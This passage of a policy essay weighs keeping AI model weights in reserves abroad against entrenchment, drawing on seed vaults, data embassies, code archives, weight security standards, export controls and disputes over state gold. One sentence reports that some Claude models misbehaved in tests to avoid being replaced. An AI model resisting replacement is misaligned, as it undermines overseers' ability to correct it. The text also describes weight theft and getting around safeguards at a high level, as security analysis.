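These terms are much firmer than the seed vault's. Norway's deposit agreement creates no rights under international law, while Estonia's is between two states under international and European Union law. Three arbitrators settle any dispute between them, and if one side refuses to appoint its arbitrator, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so. Either government must give 24 months' notice to end the agreement, twice what Norway must give a seed depositor.

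Under Article 10, Luxembourg may afterwards hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect the data as it does its own archives and release it only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". The negotiators presumably had a foreign occupation in mind. The immunity is less useful against a takeover from within, because it bars Luxembourg's authorities from the data but leaves the Estonian government in full control.

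The agreement lets Estonia decide how often to update the copies. Estonia does not appear to have needed the copies to recover from a real loss, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work in an emergency.

It also took time to set up, even though the two countries were friendly members of the European Union and neither was in a crisis. Their governments signed a preliminary memorandum in November 2016 and the agreement itself in June 2017. Luxembourg's government submitted the bill to approve the agreement to parliament that September, ten months after the memorandum, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017). Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

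### Ukraine's registers leave the country

Ukraine had to make its arrangements in a hurry. Parliament passed a first law on cloud services only a week before the invasion. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, credits that law with allowing the state to move registers abroad, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. But on 15 March 2022 parliament also passed Law No. 7152, which expressly allowed backup copies in other countries. It got 345 votes (226 were needed), and the cabinet had already adopted a similar resolution, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada supports creation of backup copies of public information resources*.

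The law covers registers of land, buildings, property rights, companies and the population, among others. Transparency International Ukraine explains that the state could store the copies either in foreign clouds or on separate storage devices in its diplomatic missions.

Embassies would suit AI models well. The Vienna Convention already protects an embassy's premises and papers, so a government could keep a drive there without a new treaty. Kimi K3 fits on one portable drive, so a government could send a copy to each of its embassies. But few embassies would have the chips to run it, and embassy staff take orders from the government at home.

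Most accounts of Ukraine's data transfer say the data went to the cloud. Ukraine's digital ministry told dev.ua that within 48 hours of the invasion Amazon had delivered Snowball devices, portable units for moving large amounts of data. Amazon also provided 10 million gigabytes of cloud storage, enough for more than 6,000 copies of K3. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also offered cloud services, and the Polish government set up separate infrastructure for the tax register.

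Ukraine's government first moved data to the safer west of the country and then to other countries. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Russian missiles damaged a government data centre early in the war, after officials had moved its data to a cloud abroad. This transfer is the closest digital counterpart to ICARDA's experience, though Ukraine did not have to regrow what it had stored.

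Ukraine was meanwhile negotiating with Estonia, France and other countries to store more data. The talks covered privacy law and whether the host would help fight off a cyberattack. Estonia had raised the same questions with Luxembourg, but in peacetime. In June 2022 the deputy digital minister, George Dubinskiy, said that about 150 registers or backup copies had moved abroad or were under discussion, according to GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*. By February 2025, according to Fedorov, the state had moved more than 100 registers and other systems to the cloud. That month the government adopted rules that let the data stay abroad after the war, so the emergency measure may become permanent.

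### A cyberattack on the registers and their backups

On 19 December 2024 Russian hackers attacked the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers, and the ministry had to suspend its main systems. The hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data they reached, including backups on servers in Poland (Diakonov, 2024, *Largest cyberattack on Ukraine's state registers*). For several weeks people could not sell cars, file legal claims or register marriages digitally.

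The hackers cannot have destroyed every copy. The next day Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that all the registers had backups from 18 December and that recovery would take one or two weeks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Premier says restoration of Justice Ministry registers will take one to two*. Recovery took longer, with the civil registry working again on 4 January, the company register on 9 January and the others later that month. Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* (2025) reports that the justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said no data had been lost.

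It is unclear whether the backups the ministry used were in Ukraine or abroad, and whether the hackers really reached the servers in Poland. In the Estonian Information System Authority's interview *Head of SSSCIP*, Oleksandr Potii, who heads Ukraine's cyber-protection agency, said organisations must store backups in an environment isolated from the systems in daily use. A backup in another country is still exposed if hackers who break into the main system can use it to log in to the backup.

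Commercial clouds do not always keep copies far enough apart. Cloud companies usually protect customers' data by spreading it among several buildings in the same region. In 2026 Iranian drones and missiles struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the usual safeguards failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). A reserve that rented cloud storage would have to check where the company kept each copy.

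### The Arctic Code Vault

GitHub, the website where programmers share much of the world's open-source software, has a backup in Svalbard. The backup is in the Arctic World Archive, a store for digital records in the same disused coal mine as the Nordic Gene Bank's first seed backup. The Norwegian company Piql and the state-owned mining company Store Norske set up the archive. It became an independent foundation in 2025, according to the archive.

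On 2 February 2020 GitHub copied every public project that had been active recently or was popular enough. Piql wrote the 21 terabytes of data onto 186 reels of film, mostly as patterns of tiny squares like QR codes (GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*). The film needs no electricity, and GitHub expects it to last 1,000 years. At that density, K3 would need about 14 reels, so the film could hold a large modern model.

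GitHub's snapshot contains few model weights, however. GitHub left out binary files (files that only a computer can read) larger than 100 kilobytes, except in projects that at least 250 users had marked with a star. Weights are nearly always binary files far larger than that. Any weights in the snapshot are from early 2020 and belong to models much weaker than today's. The archive's other customers mostly store cultural material. Arctic World Archive's *Deposited data in 2026* (2026) lists a film of Roald Amundsen's expedition to the South Pole and a documentary about a charity single.

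GitHub did more than most to help future users who might have nobody to ask. Each reel starts with a guide in five languages that people can read without a computer. In 2022 GitHub added what it calls the Tech Tree, a collection of works explaining how people make software, how computers work and what technologies they depend on. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) describes this and the decorated steel vault, which is meant to persuade people centuries from now that the reels inside are important. A reserve of AI models would need a more practical guide, for engineers who understand computers but not the particular model.

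The snapshot is now almost seven years old. GitHub planned to review the project every five years and perhaps take another snapshot, according to its *FAQ*, but it doesn't appear to have announced one. It also cannot remove anything from the film. New management could not erase a project by sending a command, as it could on a server, but if a developer finds a dangerous flaw in old code, the flawed version stays on the film too.

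To get data back, a customer requests it through Piql's online platform. The reel goes onto a reader at the vault, and the customer receives the files online or on a portable device, according to Blocks and Files. Nobody appears to have recovered a lost GitHub project this way. People would seldom need to, because the Internet Archive and Software Heritage have newer copies that are easier to reach.

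The archive accepts deposits three times a year, according to the BBC, and the seed vault normally opens equally often. That would be too infrequent for a reserve of current AI models, which quickly become outdated. GitHub presents Svalbard's demilitarised status as an advantage of the site, but the Svalbard Treaty does not give the film immunity comparable to that of Estonia's servers.

### Software Heritage and its mirrors

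Software Heritage tries to collect all publicly available source code. Inria, France's national computing institute, launched it in 2016, and it works with UNESCO. By early 2026 it held more than 27.8 billion distinct files, according to Software Heritage (2026). It regularly copies whatever has changed on GitHub and similar sites, and it keeps its copy of a project even if the owner later deletes the original.

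People have recovered lost software from this archive. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that a small program from the British government's trade department had disappeared from GitHub. Software Heritage had copied it that April. Willison has put the program back online, and *Downloading archived Git repositories from archive.softwareheritage.org* explains how to download it from the archive with its complete history of changes.

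Software Heritage also helped with a much larger rescue of 250,000 projects on Bitbucket, another code-sharing site. A specialist team retrieved the projects, checked that they were complete and made them available straight away to people whose code had disappeared.

Software Heritage protects its collection with mirrors, which are full copies that other institutions run independently under an agreement. An Italian research agency, ENEA, opened the first in December 2023, and Greece's national research network, GRNET, opened another in 2025. Institutions in Germany and Spain are preparing their own. If Inria lost its funding or the French government ordered the archive to close, the mirrors could stay online under different management and national laws.

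A mirror takes a lot of work to set up. According to Software Heritage (2025), GRNET needed 12 months to copy more than 20 billion files and has promised to support its mirror for only three years from May 2025. Model weights would be far easier to mirror because a model like K3 is a modest number of large files, while mirroring Software Heritage means copying billions of small ones and keeping track of how they fit together.

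Software Heritage probably has the source code of vLLM and similar programs for running models, since they are public projects on GitHub. A reserve could use it as a second source for that code, but not as a store of weights, because it doesn't actively collect binary files. Software Heritage also gives each file an identifier calculated from the file's contents, much like a checksum, so anyone can confirm that a mirror has supplied the right version. This method became an international standard in 2025, according to Software Heritage (2026).

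The Software Heritage page about mirrors begins with Thomas Jefferson's advice to save records by multiplying copies, "not by vaults and locks". This advice works for software that anyone may read, but an AI company that considers its weights too dangerous or too valuable to publish cannot follow it, because each mirror would give another group of people the full model.

### What AI companies have promised

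On 4 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* also covers future models in significant internal use, which could include a powerful model that the company never releases. The promise lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

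Anthropic preserves its models partly because some users prefer older ones and researchers want to compare them with newer ones. In tests, some Claude models had also misbehaved to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes the prospect of preservation will make this less likely. It adds, more speculatively, that models might have interests of their own. These reasons have little to do with political power.

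Anthropic also promised to write a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. The commitment does not mention the serving code, which Anthropic would also need to bring an old model back.

Anthropic described the promise as a small, cheap first step. Storing weights is cheap, but keeping models available is not, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models the company runs. As an exception, Anthropic still runs Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024 that it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use it and others can ask for access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), but Anthropic has not promised this for other models. Because Opus 3 has been kept running, the case does not show that the company could restart a model that had spent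 years in storage.

The promise is a limited safeguard against entrenchment. It ends if the company closes. New managers could drop it, and the announcement names no outside body that could hold them to it. Anthropic doesn't disclose where it stores the weights. Some could be on servers outside the United States, but whoever controlled the company might still be able to delete them.

In November 2025, the commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Other companies may have made similar promises since.

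The Internet Archive's new Swiss foundation, which plans to preserve AI models as a historical record, could keep copies outside the United States and beyond AI companies' control. But historians can wait years for a model, so the archive might not hold the recent one that people resisting a new dictatorship would need. The foundation would also need the companies' cooperation to get weights that they keep secret.

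Many copies of publicly downloadable models already exist around the world. These models range from Kimi K3 to small research models such as the one in *WhAM (Whale Acoustics Model) weights* (2025), a 3.1-gigabyte download from the research archive Zenodo.

### How these reserves compare with the seed vault

| Reserve | What it holds | Who controls the copies | Legal protection | Updates | Recovery after a loss |
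|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard seed vault | Duplicates of crop seeds | Each depositor; Norway guards them | Contract under Norwegian law | When depositors send more seeds | ICARDA, from 2015 |
| Estonia's data embassy | Ten priority databases | Estonian government | Immunity under an agreement between states | Estonia decides | None known |
| Ukraine's registers abroad | Many state registers and other systems | Ukrainian government, using other companies' and states' facilities | Ukrainian law, contracts and the host countries' laws | Varies by register | Data survived a missile strike; unclear after the 2024 cyberattack |
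| Arctic Code Vault | Public software from February 2020 | GitHub and the Arctic World Archive | No special immunity | No new snapshot known | None known |
| Software Heritage | Public source code | Software Heritage and independent mirrors | Ordinary law and agreements with mirrors | Continual | Yes, including the British program |
| Anthropic's retired models | Weights and reports | Anthropic | A public promise | As models are released or retired | None known |

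Of the digital reserves in the table, only Anthropic's is meant to keep the weights of leading AI models, and it is the only one without a known custodian or host outside the organisation that made the originals. The other reserves show that outside custody is practical for very large collections. An AI company could send its weights abroad with ordinary equipment, so the main obstacles are secrecy, law and any reluctance to give up some control.

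Estonia's agreement would be a good legal model for a government that owned an AI system. A private company could not sign such an agreement because it is not a state. A government or an international organisation would have to deposit the weights for it, and would then have some power over them. ICARDA did not need another depositor because it is an international organisation.

None of these reserves is known to have the computing power for a large model either. Estonia can run government services from Luxembourg, but a server that handles pension records cannot run a model like K3. If a reserve held only a model's files, its users would have to find chips during the crisis, perhaps from a cloud company that the new ruler could pressure.

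## How could copies kept abroad be protected from theft and misuse?

A thief who stole a box of seeds from the Svalbard vault would gain little, because NordGen publishes an inventory of the seeds and depositors already share the same material with breeders. The weights of a leading AI model are usually secret, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's consent. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

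Nobody can undo the theft of a model file. The owner may not even notice it, because copying the file leaves the original in place with the same checksum, whereas a stolen seed box would be missing from the shelf.

A reserve meant to help one country escape a dictatorship could entrench one elsewhere if a hostile state stole the model. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, lists this among the dangers of theft: such a state could use a stolen model for its army and for surveillance, to establish "stable totalitarianism".

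### How many copies to keep

Each extra site makes losing every copy less likely but gives thieves another place to try. Suppose that each year, every site has a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy and a 1 per cent chance of a thief copying it. Suppose also that the risks at different sites are independent and that custodians replace lost copies at the end of each year.

The model is lost only if every site loses its copy in the same year, and with *n* sites the chance of that is 0.02ⁿ. But a thief needs only one copy, and the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

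| Sites | Chance of losing every copy in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 5 | About 1 in 310 million | 4.9% | 39.5% |

Adding a second site lowers the yearly chance of losing every copy by almost 2 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about 1 point. That is worth doing unless a theft would be more than about twice as harmful as losing every copy. A third site lowers the chance of total loss by only 0.04 points and adds almost another point of theft risk, so it makes sense only if total loss would be at least 25 times as harmful as a theft. A fourth site makes sense only if total loss would be at least about 1,240 times as harmful as a theft.

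The best number of copies therefore depends heavily on how much harm a thief could do. If a model's weights are already public, a theft does no extra harm, and custodians can keep copies in as many places as they like. On these numbers, two or perhaps three well-guarded sites would be enough for a secret and dangerous model.

Real sites are not independent. As with seeds, one event that can reach every copy sets a minimum risk of loss that extra sites cannot reduce. Shared weaknesses can, however, make theft less likely. If five sites use the same software, a thief who finds a flaw in it can break into all of them, but five stolen copies do little more harm than one. The yearly chance of a theft would be closer to 1 per cent than to the 4.9 per cent for independent sites. Running each site differently helps against loss but gives thieves more kinds of defence to test.

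Thieves can also pick the weakest site. If four sites each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of theft and a fifth had a 5 per cent chance, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 5.4 per cent. Closing the fifth site would cut it to 0.4 per cent and still leave four copies.

### How well AI companies protect their weights

The usual yardstick for protecting weights is a set of five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and some insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer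 a top target, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

By December 2026 the leading American companies were still around the middle of this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article in which two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

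According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The company said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and added that no other leading developer met the standard either. It has kept adding protections since then. In October 2026 it set itself new goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

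If these companies cannot reliably keep out a determined state, a small foreign host with an internet connection probably couldn't either. But a stored copy doesn't have to serve customers, so the host could keep it offline, on an encrypted drive in a safe. Thieves would then have to get someone into the room. If the yearly chance of theft were 5 per cent for a company's own systems and 0.5 per cent for the offline copy, adding the copy would raise the total only to about 5.5 per cent. The offline copy would be most exposed during deliveries and restart drills.

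*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what level 5 might require, written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

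Under the draft, computers with direct access to the weights would sit in an isolated area called a weight enclave, inside a larger network with no outside connections. Each enclave would have to be in a single building, though a company could link several sites. Every linked site would have to meet the same requirements, so a company could not hold its reserve to a lower standard.

The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. At one megabit per second, a thief would need almost five months to send out Kimi K3's weights, which would give guards plenty of time to notice. Staff who needed to move the weights would carry them out on encrypted drives. This arrangement would suit a reserve, since a depositor might send a new version only a few times a year.

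Finding trustworthy staff would be harder than obtaining drives. Thiergart and colleagues want close background checks and at least two people present in sensitive areas, but they are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help. For a reserve abroad, the host and the depositor would also have to agree on which government should do the vetting. The host might refuse to let a foreign state investigate its citizens, and the depositor might not trust the host's own checks.

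Outside organisations have already been a weak point for Anthropic. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. They took no weights, but the flaw had been open for several weeks before an outsider reported it. A foreign custodian would be another outside organisation, and it would hold the whole model.

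Encryption would reduce the damage from a stolen drive, and the depositor could split the decryption key among, for example, five holders, at least three of whom would have to cooperate to open the files. But a thief could keep the drive until someone found a way to break the encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. Faisal reports that eight technology companies then urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

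Stealing an encrypted file to decrypt later is less worrying for weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model that leads the field today may be ordinary by the time a thief can open it. The theft would still matter if the model contained knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a weapon. Custodians could re-encrypt their own copies with newer methods, but this would not protect a copy that had already been stolen.

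### Could a government forbid or recall a foreign deposit?

Most leading AI companies outside China are American, so US export law would determine whether many of the strongest models could enter a reserve abroad. The law changed twice in 2026 and now has no standing category for model weights.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control category for the weights of certain very advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights secret. The category was part of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule would have allowed companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published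 ones.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule was still legally in effect, which left companies to decide how far to comply. The government formally rescinded most of the rule, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

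An episode in June 2026 suggests that American companies would be unwise to assume they can now send their weights to a foreign custodian without permission. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign national access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

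Two weeks later a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* also reports that Anthropic had strengthened the models' safeguards.

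The letter's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two grounds for it, a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require licences when goods might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers to cover every foreigner in the world. It also noted that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

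That argument would be weaker for a reserve. Anthropic's customers were using a model on the company's own computers, whereas a depositor would send the model files to another country, which is much closer to an ordinary export. So the US government could probably forbid a foreign deposit, and the June letter shows that it could act against a single company without first writing a general rule.

The First Amendment might limit this power. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the protections that speech would receive. Even if courts treated publishing weights as speech, they might not treat sending a secret copy to a custodian the same way.

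Recalling a deposit would be harder than forbidding one. The US government could revoke a licence, but it could not remove a drive from a building in another country without the host country's help. It could order the American depositor to ask for the drive back, and try to stop the custodian from giving the drive to anyone else, because the June letter covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Under similar terms, a custodian in Luxembourg might need an American licence to give a model to a government in exile, even if that government had fled from the officials who issue the licences.

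The custodian's own government might protect it from penalties, but could risk losing access to American chips, on which most hosts would depend. The November rule already requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Those threats concern chips, but a government could use the same pressure on a country that refused to return a model.

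Manuals, code and training records could need a licence too. Mayer Brown explains that American export law covers "technology", including information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. It is unclear when a model's documentation would meet that definition, so a depositor would have to check whether each item in the reserve needs a licence, not just the weights.

A democratic government could have good reasons to refuse permission for a copy abroad, since a rival state might find it easier to steal from a foreign site. A company would be more likely to get approval if it applied in peacetime, named a well-protected host and obtained permission in advance for the custodian to release the files. Published weights avoid most of these difficulties. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control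 of a model once they publish its weights.

### Should anyone store a dangerous model?

Some people would object to any reserve of powerful models, however well guarded. Most of the abilities that make a model worth keeping also make it worth stealing. For example, a model that could help an opposition movement defend its networks might also help criminals attack a hospital's. Objectors could add that states and criminals steal secrets every year, while entrenchment by AI has not yet happened.

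The developer already has the model, so a reserve adds to an existing danger. But developers retire old models and could delete them, while a reserve would keep its copies for years. Three measures would make those copies less dangerous, though each would also make the reserve less useful.

The simplest protection is to store only less capable models. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption suggests a practical limit, which is to accept a secret model only once published models are at least as powerful. A thief would then gain little that was not already available. Published models would still carry their own risks, as CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A reserve would not reduce those risks or add much to them.

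The drawback is that the reserve would always be behind the newest models. By Raschka's estimate, the delay in early December 2026 was about three months. An opposition movement could run public services with a model that old, but it might lose a cyber conflict with a ruler who had the newest one. The reserve would be valuable mainly for its records, tested software and ready-to-use chips.

A second approach is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Developers can leave the relevant texts out of the training data, or train a finished model to stop using what it has learned. Changing a finished model is cheaper but less secure, because a thief who has the weights may be able to restore the knowledge with further training. Developers have to exclude the texts before training begins, and a thief who had those texts could still try to train the model on them.

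Removing knowledge from a model works best when few honest users need that knowledge. An opposition movement could do without instructions for making a pathogen, but it would need to understand how people attack computers to defend its own. The altered model would also differ from the one the developer had tested and the public had used, so the custodian would need new test results. Removing specific facts would do little about general abilities such as planning and programming, which a dictator could use to automate a police force.

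The last option is to store the training data and methods without the weights. A criminal gang could not do much with them, because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, but neither could a government in exile. A hostile state might have enough accelerators, and could use the methods to build several generations of models, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model to start from.

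Methods are also hard to protect because, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are scattered among code, documents, messages and people's memories. The report counts 44 ways to steal them, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and warns that disclosing the methods could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. A good reserve would gather as much of this material as possible in one place and explain it clearly to outsiders, which would also make a thief's work much easier.

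Developers could combine these approaches. They could keep many copies of published models, together with the software to run them, since theft would hardly matter. They could limit the strongest secret models to one or two offline copies and keep the training methods somewhere else, so that a single break-in would not yield both. If no foreign site could protect a secret model at least as well as its developer does, it would be safer to deposit the model only after published models had caught up.

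## Who could withdraw a reserve if its depositor were captured?

When ICARDA asked for its seeds in September 2015, its managers were working from other countries and nobody else claimed to run the organization. Fighters had occupied its station, but Norway would not have accepted a letter signed by them as a request from ICARDA.

A group that used AI to entrench itself might leave no manager free to write such a letter. The most likely depositors of a leading model are the company that trained it and the government that oversees the company, and the group would want to control both. ICARDA's experience offers little guidance here, but disputes over gold and money that states keep abroad are more useful.

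### The vault's rule applied to three depositors

Norway may return a box only to the depositor, its legal successor or someone the depositor names. Suppose an AI company had stored its weights abroad on the same terms.

If a war drove the company out of its offices but its directors escaped, they could write to the host and get their files, just as ICARDA got its seeds. The host would not have to judge their reasons, so it could act quickly.

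The same rule would help a ruler who forced the chief executive to sign the notice, or who replaced the board under an emergency law and had the new board sign. The contract with the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food has no clause about coercion, but it is governed by Norwegian law, which, like most legal systems, does not hold people to promises made under a serious threat of violence. However, the host would have to learn of the threat, and a newly appointed board might sign willingly. The ministry has up to a year to return a box, so it could delay a suspicious request for months but would eventually have to comply.

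A ruler who controlled the company would already have the model and would gain little from another copy. The greater danger is that the ruler could have the reserve destroyed. Under clause 3.3, a depositor may tell the ministry that it wants its material neither kept nor returned, and the ministry then disposes of it. This is sensible for old seeds, but in a reserve of AI models it would let a captured company erase the copy abroad with one letter.

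A host could prevent a captured depositor from removing the reserve by giving the depositor copies on request, keeping the stored set, and handling deletion requests separately. The drawback is that a company might have a good reason to delete a model, such as a dangerous ability that it discovered after the deposit.

The rule also fails if two boards each claim to run the company. The contract provides for arbitration between the parties, but this dispute would be over which board represents the company. A cautious host would release nothing until a court or its own government told it which board to obey. The Bank of England has faced this problem for years.

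### Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England

Venezuela's central bank keeps about 31 tonnes of gold in London. In 2018 Nicolás Maduro's government asked for some of it back, and the Bank of England declined, citing rules against money laundering, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Early in 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-led National Assembly elected in 2015, as Venezuela's president. Guaidó appointed a second board for the central bank while the first remained in place.

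Maduro's board sued in 2020. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges must accept the British government's statement about who was president. Venezuela's highest court had annulled Guaidó's appointments, but in 2022 a British judge refused to recognize those rulings, so Guaidó's board won. bne IntelliNews reports that the British judgments remain in effect.

The British decisions stopped Maduro from spending the gold, but they didn't make it available to the winning board or anyone else. Guaidó never controlled the country, and the opposition assembly voted to dissolve his interim government at the end of 2022.

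In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez became interim president. Britain did not recognise the new government either. Fox News reports that Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, told parliament on 5 January that it was important to keep up pressure for a transition to democracy. Asked about the gold, she said the Bank of England had to make its own decisions, according to Egypt Independent. But on 1 April the United States lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. lifts sanctions on Venezuela’s acting President Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) describes as a strong signal of recognition.

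The two claimants began to cooperate after earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June. Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026) reports that in August, after two weeks of talks brokered by the United States, the government and a delegation from the 2015 assembly agreed to seek the gold together and spend it on reconstruction. La Verdad's *Gobierno interino celebra que Reino Unido designará embajador y apuesta por recuperar* (2026) reports that the opposition leaders María Corina Machado and Edmundo González were not involved. It also reports that Britain announced on 15 September that it would send an ambassador to Caracas.

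Under the August agreement, the money would pass through accounts at the US Treasury, and international firms would audit the spending on housing, health centres and schools. The Financial Times reported a plan to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it might serve as security for government loans (cited in 田, 2026, *委内瑞拉代总统要求英格兰银行归还黄金储备*).

In October the two sides agreed to form a joint committee to negotiate with Britain. *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that a week later Rodríguez ordered the foreign ministry and the attorney general's office to demand the gold. On 27 November the ruling party announced that a senior British official would soon visit Caracas. *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los «próximos días»* (El Sol de Margarita, 2026) reports that three delegates from each side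 would then travel to London. The gold was still in London eight years after Maduro's government first asked for it.

The gold gained value during the delay. Thirty-one tonnes is just under a million ounces, worth about 1.25 billion dollars at late-2018 prices and roughly 4 billion by August 2026. An AI model would have lost nearly all its practical value in that time, since the best language models of 2018 could not reliably write a coherent page.

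A reserve of AI models would have an advantage in a dispute like this, because the host could give each board a copy of a model, whereas the Bank of England could not give both boards the same gold. If one board already controlled the company, it would gain little from another copy, while the other would get a model it lacked. But copying would also reward anyone who could invent a plausible claim, so it would be much safer with a model whose weights were already public.

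### The Afghan central bank's reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about 7 billion dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The central bank's governor fled, and the Taliban appointed a replacement. The Taliban now controlled the central bank's offices, staff and records, much as a ruler might gain control of an AI company's. The United States did not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government and froze the money.

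Under American law, the Secretary of State can certify to the Federal Reserve which representative has authority over a foreign state's account, and the bank can then act on that person's instructions. The United States used this procedure in January 2019 to give Guaidó control of Venezuelan accounts. It is quick and clear, but it makes access to the money depend on the host country's foreign policy.

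In February 2022 President Biden set aside half of the Afghan reserves for the Afghan people. The other half stayed in New York while families of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks tried to claim it to satisfy judgments they had won against the Taliban. A federal judge ruled against them in 2023. Paying the Taliban's debts with the Afghan state's money would have meant treating the Taliban as the Afghan government, and the judge held that courts had no power to do that. The families appealed.

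In September 2022, 13 months after Kabul fell, the United States moved the first half to a new fund in Switzerland. Its four trustees were two Afghan economists, an American official and a Swiss official. By early 2025 the fund had grown to nearly 4 billion dollars but had paid out nothing for Afghans. Neither half had been returned to the central bank by then, and it is unclear whether that has changed.

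The freeze kept the reserves from the Taliban, but it also deprived an economy in crisis of its central bank's savings. The host could see who had taken over because the Taliban had seized the capital by force. Plotters who worked through a company's board or an emergency law would be harder to identify.

### A depositor with international status

Having an international organisation like ICARDA as the depositor would help protect a reserve against capture. If such an organisation deposited a model on a company's behalf, a ruler who took over the company would not gain the right to withdraw or delete the model. The organisation would have to make the deposit before the takeover, because afterwards the company might refuse to hand over the files.

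A captured company could still stop sending new versions. The ruler of a powerful country could also cut the body's funding, threaten its employees' relatives or persuade friendly governments to vote for a more obedient board. ICARDA's income from CGIAR fell sharply in 2025 without anyone trying to coerce it, so a hostile government could probably do serious damage.

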